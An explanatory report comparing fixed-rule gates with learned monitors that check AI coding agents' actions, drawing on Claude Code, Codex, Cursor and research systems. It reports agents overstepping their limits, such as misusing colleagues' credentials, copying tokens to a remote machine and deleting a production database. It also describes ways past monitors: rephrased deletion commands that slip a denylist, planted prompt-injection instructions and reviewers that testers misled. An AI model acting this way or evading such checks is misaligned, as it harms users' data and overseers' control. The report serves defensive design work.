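# Fixed rules or learned monitors: how to gate the actions of AI coding agents

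## What a gate on an agent's actions does, and the two ways to build one

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are programs that use a large language model to do software work. They read and edit a project's files, run tests and send changes to other machines, often without the user watching each step. They usually have the user's own access to files, networks and passwords, so one wrong command can destroy work or expose secrets.

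A gate is a check that decides, before an agent's action runs, whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. Some people who build gates want only rules that a person has written in advance, some trust a second trained model to read the action in context, and some combine the two. The choice affects most paying users of Claude Code, for whom a model-based gate became the default in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

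### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions. Most developers call this software the harness, though Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* calls it a scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each a named function with parameters. The shell tool, for example, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `cat README.md` in a given folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle can include hundreds of calls in a single turn, and it ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

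A tool call does nothing on the machine until the harness acts on it, and a gate checks the call before that happens. If the gate allows the call, the harness runs it. If the gate blocks the call, the model receives a refusal instead of a result, and the loop continues. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), the refusal includes a reason so that the agent can plan again. If the gate asks, the loop waits for a person. Claude Code's written permission rules come in the same three types (allow, ask and deny). The harness checks deny rules first, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes these rules from prompt instructions, which influence what the model attempts but do not determine what the harness runs.

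A designer also has to decide what happens when the gate itself fails. The harness in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets a call through if the checking code crashes, so a crash doesn't block harmless work. By contrast, Claude Code denies an action if a server-side review returns no verdict, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

Few gates examine every action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits that required no approval. The other 720 went to a reviewing model, which refused seven.

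### Why an agent proposes something harmful

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a goal of its own.

An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but takes a step the user never authorised. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish overeagerness from scheming and sabotage, where a model pursues goals that differ from the user's. They cite a report from OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, though the user had only asked it to keep the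 job alive. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as one of authorisation rather than capability. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer the boundary, and it can do damage while completing the task.

How often this happens depends heavily on the situation. Lim and Neo cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user from there, steering three recent models into one of three situations. Roughly seven in ten runs got the lowest score for overeagerness, and the situation affected the score more than the choice of model did. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models misused the colleague's login in one to six runs out of 100.

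An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch for its own. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the agent began with a routine task in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the real system. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. That would make it an honest mistake, although in cases like this it is hard to distinguish an agent misjudging a resource from one exceeding its authority.

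In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. A file might tell the agent to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent might comply. The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

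The remedy is the same in all four cases, since the gate only has to stop the action. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) makes a similar point about business rules: either an attacker or an honest error can break a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. The causes differ, however, in how much evidence they give the gate. Sending passwords to a stranger's server looks wrong whatever prompted it, but an overeager action tends to look like sensible problem-solving, and the session may contain no hostile text.

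### Lists, sandboxes and monitors

A fixed rule is a written condition that ordinary code evaluates, with the same answer every time for the same input. *Reason Less, Verify More* writes such a gate as a function,

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject},

which calls no language model and changes nothing. Most fixed rules in coding agents belong to lists. An allowlist names what may run and stops or escalates everything else. A denylist names what may not run and lets everything else pass. They part ways over commands that nobody foresaw, which an allowlist holds up and a denylist lets through.

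UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, shows that such rules match the literal text of a command. A deny rule for `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders without confirmation, stops commands that begin with those characters, but not the same deletion inside a script or in a command the agent passes to a second shell. The slides therefore separate when an agent must ask permission from what it can access, and use a sandbox to control access. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network connections the agent's processes can use. These limits apply however the agent words a command, but they cannot distinguish a good use of a permitted connection from a bad one.

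A learned monitor is a trained model, usually a language model, that reads a proposed action and judges whether to allow it. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both work this way, and they give the model some of the conversation as well as the command.

Two error rates describe how well any of these gates performs. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the gate produces the counts below. "Stops" covers both blocking and asking.

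| | Gate stops it | Gate lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless action | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. Recall is one minus this rate, 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Because the two rates have different denominators, a gate with a low false positive rate can still stop more harmless actions than harmful ones. This gate stops 49 harmless actions and 15 harmful ones.

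Published rates also depend on what is counted. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) had models check each action against 23 prohibitions at once. When each rule was described in one sentence, one model raised a false alarm in 2.49% of its judgments on single rules but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions, because a false alarm on any one rule was enough to interrupt the action.

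### Two questions that the debate often merges

A gate's decision procedure can be written by a person or learned from data. Separately, the gate can decide by applying a fixed computation to named features or by open-ended interpretation of text. Discussions of "rules versus AI" conflate these two distinctions.

| | Fixed computation on named features | Open reading of text |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by hand** | Regular-expression denylist | Written policy that a reader interprets |
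| **Fitted to data** | Fitted risk score | Language-model reviewer |

A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, and a denylist of such patterns is hand-written and mechanical throughout. A language-model reviewer is the reverse on both counts. The fitted risk score is the case that the usual debate forgets. Imagine a team with records of past actions, each marked harmful or harmless, and three yes-or-no features: whether the action deletes something (D), whether it touches a shared server (S), and whether the user named the target (N). A standard statistical fit might yield, with weights invented here for illustration,

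score = −4 + 2D + 3S − 3N, and probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

Deleting something on a shared server that the user did not name scores 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. If the user did name it, the score falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12. The weights come from data, but the code that applies them is as predictable as any denylist, and anyone can inspect it. Many of the formulas in the older research on expert judgment also had weights fitted to data, so a result in their favour does not necessarily support hand-written rules.

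Filling in N for the score requires reading, and *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a model to do it. Before each call that would change something, the model estimates the probability that the user requested it, and the gate flags the call if the estimate is 0.05 or lower.

The remaining cell, top right, covers gates that are only partly hand-written. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that follows a written policy, which companies can edit. A trained model interprets that policy, so the documentation does not present the reviewer's decisions as a deterministic guarantee. Hong and colleagues divide guardrails into "symbolic" ones, which work by deduction, and "neural" ones, which work by induction. They class systems in which a model writes the checking code as neural. That seems right when the model writes new code for each request. But once someone has reviewed the code and frozen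 it, its behaviour is as fixed as that of any other program, although the rule it encodes may still be a bad one.

### The branch-deletion example

An incident from Anthropic's log shows why the choice between these designs matters, and the rest of this report uses it as an example. Programmers use a system called git to keep separate lines of work in "branches". Each programmer has branches on their own machine, and the team has shared ones on a server, which git usually calls `origin`. A user told an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them.

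The user may well have meant only the local branches. According to Linux Handbook, `git branch -d` removes a local branch, while `git push origin --delete` removes one from the server. The two deletions also differ in how easily anyone can undo them. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes that it has no such checkpoint for actions on remote systems.

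Suppose the agent proposes `git push origin --delete fix/cart-total`. A fixed rule that matches command text can check only that string. A denylist entry for `git push` followed by `--delete` blocks it. But Git's manual also allows deleting a branch by putting a colon before its name, and the entry does not match `git push origin :fix/cart-total`. A ban on every `git push` would block both commands, but also the ordinary uploads that make up much of an agent's work.

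A more careful programmer could write a rule that queries the repository and lets the agent delete only branches it created in the session. This is still a fixed rule, and it would decide many cases correctly, but it can't easily account for what the user meant. Code could search the user's message for the branch name, but the name also appears in requests to keep the branch, such as "leave fix/cart-total alone".

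A learned monitor reads the user's message along with the command. Anthropic's reasons for blocking this action draw on both: the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only local branches. If the user had written "delete fix/cart-total from the server", the same command would have been what they asked for. A rule that reads only the command must treat the two conversations alike, so it either makes the wrong decision in one or interrupts the user in both. The monitor can distinguish them, but it can still make mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its model had identified the danger but mistaken a loosely related remark for consent.

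There are three views on what should decide such a case. The first is that fixed, written rules alone should decide, because they can rule an action out, while a trained model can only make it less likely. Hong and colleagues state this argument. The second is that a learned monitor should decide in context, even though the gate then "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", as Trębacz and colleagues put it. The third, which Beno and others hold, combines the two. A model scores the action against each written rule, and ordinary code turns the scores into a decision to allow, block or ask.

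## The case for gates made only of fixed rules

The argument for fixed rules comes largely from computer security, where engineers have had to contain untrusted programs since the early 1970s. Security engineers see a coding agent as another such program, because it runs with a user's authority and nobody can fully predict what it will do. Their usual solution is to put a small piece of ordinary code between the program and anything it could damage.

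### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that assumed a hostile user who could write and run any program. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a component that checks a record of who may do what whenever a program tries to access data. The monitor has to run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

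Anderson's view of testing helps explain the size requirement. "Tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system to expose its flaws, had succeeded in every case the panel knew of. But Anderson argued that if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because a team's results depend on the skill of its members, so assurance had to come from the design.

The first of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is to keep the mechanism small and simple. Somebody has to inspect the code line by line, because ordinary users don't try forbidden paths and so won't notice a mistake that opens one. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to grant access only where a rule permits it, which an allowlist does and a denylist doesn't. Someone will complain if an entry is missing from an allowlist, but an entry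 missing from a denylist may go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder also call for complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object.

A learned monitor can meet the first of Anderson's requirements, because the harness can call it before every action. Whether it resists tampering is less clear, since it reads text that an attacker may have written. It fails the third requirement because a large language model consists of billions of learned numbers, with no line that forbids deleting shared branches. Its developers can only test it on examples, so, like the Air Force with Anderson's tiger teams, they learn only about the cases tried. The same problem affects much ordinary software, however. A gate with ten rules is small, but the code that works out what a shell command will do may be large.

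### What a written rule offers

The rule in the branch-deletion example lets an agent delete only branches it created in the session. A security team can read, debate and test this rule before any agent runs. If it later blocks an action it should allow, the log shows which rule did it, and someone can edit that line and rerun the tests. The operator of a learned monitor can change its instructions or retrain it, but either change may alter decisions unrelated to the failure.

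An agent also can't talk its way past the rule. If it has convinced itself that the user wants the branches deleted, it can write a persuasive explanation, but the rule doesn't take that explanation as input. Such a rule takes almost no time to evaluate, so a harness can apply it to every action instead of a selected few. Some advocates also cite old studies in which formulas predicted better than experts.

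The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the best-known short version of the objection in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day Anthropic released auto mode. He was unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature", and wanted a deterministic sandbox instead. He also noted that auto mode's default permissions let an agent install the packages a project lists, so they don't protect against a package that an attacker has corrupted. An allowlist that permitted the same installs would have the same weakness, but a sandbox would at least limit what the installed code could reach. When Anthropic reported in August 2026 that auto mode would have blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a controlled test, he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step. But he pointed to the remaining 11% and asked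 for more independent confirmation.

A reader can work out what verdict a short rule will give on commands that nobody has tried yet. An operator could force a model to return the same verdict for identical text and still have no idea what it would return if the agent reworded the command, so randomness is probably not the main issue.

### A request is not enforcement

Many teams write their restrictions in plain language and put them in the agent's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of the paper's examples, an agent deleted a production database although its instructions clearly prohibited any changes. The restriction was precise enough for access-control software to enforce, but the operator relied on the model to comply, and models make random errors, ignore instructions and follow planted ones.

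Baracaldo sorts policies by how precise they are and mechanisms by how firmly they enforce a policy. Access control is a "hard" mechanism because its result does not vary, while anything that depends on a model's judgment is "soft". Baracaldo recommends a hard mechanism wherever the policy is precise enough. For policies with no precise definition, such as a ban on flattering users into delusion, Baracaldo considers a soft mechanism the best available.

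A learned monitor is soft in Baracaldo's sense, but the harness enforces its refusals, whereas an agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt. So the argument against prompt instructions does not by itself rule out a separate monitor. It does show that precise prohibitions, such as "never touch the production database", belong in code.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to measure the difference between a rules file and a gate. Four coding agents worked on small software projects with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of similar length, or no file. Three of the agents were also tested with four temptations: a forbidden route around a service that had refused them, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out an access token, and a recommendation to install an invented package. In the first three tests, Dhuri placed a gate in front of the service to check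 each request against a fixed table of forbidden requests.

The agents rarely tried to cross a boundary. Behind the gate, they did so in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. Without the gate, and with only the neutral file, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, the runs with the rules file and those with no file always had the gate at these three boundaries, so the experiment cannot show how often the rules file alone would have stopped an agent. The file may have some effect. One agent used a stray access token in all five runs without the file but made only one attempt with it, which the gate blocked.

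The clearer result is that agents interpreted the same file differently. It included an instruction to add an "idempotency key", an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request, to any operation that a client might retry. Another instruction was to build exactly what the task asked for. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the first instruction strictly and added keys where no task had mentioned them, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. A gate applies the same table to every agent but, as Dhuri concedes, it stops only the requests that someone thought to list.

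Teams can also turn the file into checks. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that does this automatically. Agents complied with 88.3% of the rules under its checks and 67.0% when they had only the text.

### NOMOS: compile the policy once

Good rules take time to write and have to be maintained. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that produces them from an existing policy document. A language model helps translate the document, but no model takes part in the gating once the agent is running.

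The compiler first splits the document into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause five times, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary prepared by a person. Ordinary code checks every proposal against the list of available tools and repairs or discards those that could not work. The compiler then keeps the proposals that win a majority. This process reduced 79 proposals to 10 rules for the airline policy in the main experiment, and 53 to 5 for the retail policy.

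Each rule records the tools it guards, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the booking is in basic economy. Some rules block a call while a condition holds, and others block it until a condition holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, the first type lets the call through and the second type stops it. The compiler therefore defaults to the second type for confirmations, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

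While the agent works, the gate computes

check(tool, arguments, facts) → {allow, block and name the rule}.

The facts come only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. If the agent writes that the user has approved a payment, nothing changes, because the agent's statements never enter the store of facts. A confirmation works only once, so an agent that retries a failed booking has to ask the user again.

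Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules to avoid grading the gate by its own.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: data-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
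| Retail: data-changing calls that broke the policy | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The size of the fall depends partly on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" from the customer covers a whole batch of changes, the airline agent's rate without the gate is 36.8% rather than 66.3%. The gate refused 226 attempts by the airline agent, which made far fewer changes as a result but did not complete fewer tasks. A forbidden cancellation corrupts the booking data and so fails the task anyway, and after a refusal the agent can try something else. Neither change in task completion in the table is statistically significant, but the airline agent's gain is significant when a task counts only if the agent completes it two, three or four times in a row.

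Yu and colleagues also rebuilt a rival design, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change. Task completion was almost the same, at 47.2%, but the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds with the compiled rules. The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the rules needed none and took about three microseconds per decision. When a locally run model served as the verifier, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16%, half the figure for the rules. The comparison is good evidence that rules take less time and fewer model calls, but it didn't measure violations, so it gives little evidence of which design catches more of them.

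A side check suggests where code has the advantage. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, by now an old model, to judge 160 calls that their hand-written rules had already classified. The model and the rules disagreed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the model was wrong about a fact that the record settled. For instance, it placed some bookings made 23 hours earlier outside a 24-hour cancellation window. Most of the other disagreements were about what counts as a customer's confirmation, which the policy leaves open to interpretation.

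### LEANGUARD: check every call against a proved policy

NOMOS checks that its rules can function, but it proves nothing about the program that applies them. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) also wanted proofs about that program, so they wrote policies in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical theorems and check their proofs.

The harness treats each proposed call as untrusted data. It takes a snapshot of the real database, adds the record of earlier events, and derives the facts that the policy needs. These can include history, such as whether the agent looked up an order before trying to change it. The gate then decides as follows:

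allow ⇔ at least one permission applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no part of the check failed.

The gate treats missing data as a failure, so missing data can never cause it to allow an action. When it blocks one, it can send the agent the name of the broken rule and a hint about how to satisfy it.

The underlying theorem is that, for every policy and every possible history, any call the program allows satisfies the policy's meaning in formal logic. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. This is about as close as a modern gate comes to meeting Anderson's requirement of complete analysis, though only for the decision procedure. The guarantee still assumes that the snapshot is accurate and that every consequential call passes through the gate.

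Sankar and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench with five fairly small models. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. With it they executed none, which follows from the design because the same policy defined the violations and blocked them. The gate's effect on task completion is more informative. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be chance. When refusals came without an explanation, completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. Agents repeated blocked calls less often when they received the broken rule and the hint, so readable rules help agents as well as auditors.

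The gate interfered with harmless tasks much more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The researchers let the agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changing data. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, the gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing the agents' success on harmless tasks.

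Both systems had an easier job than a gate for coding agents would have. A customer-service tool such as `cancel_reservation` does one thing, and its arguments state what it will affect, whereas a shell accepts any text. Of the calls LEANGUARD blocked in the DTap attacks, it blocked 13% because they used tools whose effects it could not determine, including general shell commands. A coding agent would be of little use without the shell.

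### When the rule is wrong

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. For example, the airline's policy lets basic-economy passengers move to a better cabin if they keep their flights, but the NOMOS rule for these passengers blocks every use of the tool that makes the change. Yu and colleagues found four refusals of upgrades that the policy allowed. Their hand-written rule set contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. An outside review of the conversations by a language model revealed the mistake.

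Defenders of fixed rules reply that such an error is easy to repair, since one edit corrects every future decision. That is fair for wrongful refusals, which annoy someone, but a missing rule is easier to miss. In the retail test, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had never produced a rule. Rules may also be unable to express some parts of a real policy.

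Rules compiled by a model also depend on how that model interprets the policy. The model in NOMOS turned a clause about identifying customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because the rule also blocked the two tools that authenticate customers, no conversation could have got past it. When Yu and colleagues switched off the compiler's checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

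Those checks catch rules that cannot work, but they miss working rules that misstate the policy. In a trial with a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is when a company sends them. The rule passed every structural check. Replaying old conversations revealed the error, because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests made in successful runs. In another trial, compiling the same travel policy twice produced different rules for the calendar tool, and only one version would have stopped an attack.

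A compiled gate still has the randomness that Willison objects to, but at an earlier stage, where a person can read the result before anyone depends on it. How much this helps depends on how carefully the person reads. A model drafted LEANGUARD's policies too, and people corrected them by hand. The proofs guarantee that the gate applies its policy faithfully, even if the policy is mistaken. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a mechanism nobody can logically defeat may make people too confident about the system around it.

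Some rules work as intended but also block too much legitimate work. To resist prompt injection on AgentDojo, another benchmark of attacks, NOMOS relied mainly on rules that let an agent act only on targets the user had named. In banking tasks, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In tasks on the messaging service Slack, the attackers' success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack users ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link the user never named. The rules block such links whether a colleague or an attacker posted them.

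The request to "clean up old branches" also doesn't specify its targets. A rule that accepts only named targets would stop the agent from deleting any branches, including the local ones the user probably had in mind. After enough such refusals, the user may loosen the rule. Allowing the agent to delete any branch it finds would also let it delete shared branches.

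## The case for letting a learned monitor decide

Both versions of that rule fail because they ignore the user's message, which determines whether a command is acceptable. The same deletion command can be right in one conversation and wrong in another, so a longer allowlist or denylist doesn't help. People who favour learned monitors conclude that the gate has to read the conversation. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* makes this argument for the coding agent Cursor. It argues that the gate should check whether the user's request justifies an action, because a command's riskiness in isolation does little to show whether it should be allowed.

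Whether Claude Code's auto mode allows an action does depend on who asked for it. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, tested auto mode by instructing the agent to propose particular tool calls. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, but allowed every call presented to it when the instruction was in the user's message. The argument from intent supports roughly this behaviour, but such a gate gives little protection against a user who asks for something harmful.

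Teams also want to forbid many things that a command pattern cannot describe. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions in plain language. Only about 4–16% of the security rules that Yan extracted had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" but not a ban on putting customer secrets in logs, because something has to decide what counts as a secret and which outputs are logs. The figure somewhat overstates the need for a learned monitor, since Yan counted only controls that require no programming. For example, Claude Code has no built-in match for "Never commit secrets or tokens", but a team could add a secret scanner, which may be ordinary code.

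### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic described the design of auto mode in March 2026. Fixed rules handle most actions before the monitor is involved. Read-only tools, such as file reading and text search, are on a built-in allowlist and run immediately. Specific commands that the user has approved in advance also run immediately. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any approval broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one for every command that begins with `python`. Anthropic concedes that its list of such approvals will always be incomplete.

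Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. The monitor reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the launch of subagents (additional agents that take on part of the task). In March the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model given a long prompt.

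Anthropic's monitor works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the two stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first. Most actions pass the first stage, so the model reasons in writing only about the few that don't.

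The model is prompted to judge an action by what it would do, however the agent has worded it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model must evaluate the script's contents, which a deny rule for `rm -rf` would not examine. The model then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, checks a short list of exceptions, and considers whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In the branch-deletion example, the agent chose both the server and the pattern that selected the branches, so the monitor should block the command. Anthropic gives a similar case in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which might have been somebody else's.

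The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved an action. It also removes tool outputs because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. As a result, the monitor may lack the information to identify what a command refers to. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent found it in a query or invented it.

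Anthropic tested two other selections of text. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. When the monitor read only tool calls, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested. This result supports the argument from intent fairly directly, because a monitor that reads only tool calls has no information about what the user has permitted.

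After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. Claude Code turns to a person after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually requires one more attempt and doesn't end the task.

### What auto mode caught and missed in March 2026

Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

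| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some harmful actions that the first stage had caught. The share of overeager actions missed more than doubles. The gap between the last two rows would make sense if intent is the hard part to judge, since a data leak looks wrong whatever the user wanted. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different.

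In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a set of changes awaiting review), and the agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The monitor recognizes that the force-push is destructive but treats the user's remark as permission for it. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval as covering a later, similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

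These errors occur in the judgment that is supposed to justify using a learned monitor. A fixed ban on force-pushing would have stopped the agent, but it would also have blocked force-pushes that users explicitly requested. Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

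### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It examines only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. Before Auto-review, a person had to answer each request, and some users avoided this by writing very broad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that began with `python`. That rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data.

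The reviewer is a separate model call, which at launch went to GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues argue for the separation by saying that the main agent has learned to finish tasks, so it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. OpenAI says the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, and that it can look things up itself but rarely does. It therefore gets some evidence that auto mode withholds from its monitor, but also more text that an attacker or the agent could have influenced.

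User intent can also count in an action's favour in OpenAI's own use of Codex, where the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorised them (OpenAI, 2026). Fixed rules operate alongside the reviewer. For instance, they let common read-only commands run outside the sandbox without review, and a network policy blocks named websites.

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checked 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 reviewed actions would have interrupted someone.

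In a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of escalated actions that users had already approved. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of usability; it does not measure how many harmful actions the reviewer stops. On a synthetic set of overeager actions, covering unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, the reviewer refused 90.3%. The implied false negative rate of 9.7% is lower than auto mode's 17%, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the sets contain different actions and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

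Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands. They also don't claim it protects against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

Cursor's gate uses a small model that can open files before deciding whether to allow an action, because a command like `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. To test and tune the model, Gomes and McPeak started with about 12 hours of their colleagues' coding sessions and reduced them to 6,122 labelled examples. They added invented cases in which an agent read secrets, touched production data or followed untrusted instructions, since real sessions contained too few. They also ran the same case repeatedly and took a split result, such as six allows and four blocks, as a sign that the written policy was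 unclear. The gate blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how many of its decisions are correct.

### Does it help to train a monitor for the job?

The monitors in auto mode and Auto-review are general models with written instructions. A developer could also train a model specifically to enforce policies, or skip the separate monitor and tell the agent to follow the policy itself. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) compared these options in simulated business applications. It tested ten kinds of policy, such as a limit on the size of a transfer or a ban on changing other people's records. Every violation in the test set used a tool that the policy permitted, so a guard had to check the amount, the record or the date.

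The researchers had one model write requests meant to tempt an agent into breaking a policy, then ran the agent's calls to see what happened. They trained the guard from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on equal numbers of violations and permitted calls. Over ten rounds, they added to the training data violations the guard had missed and harmless calls it had wrongly blocked. The main results cover 535 tempting tasks and 535 harmless ones.

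| Who enforces the policy | Tempting tasks in which a violation ran | Harmless tasks refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent doesn't know the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| The agent itself, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Separate guard, prompted (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Separate guard, prompted (Qwen3-14B) | 19.6% | 3.6% |
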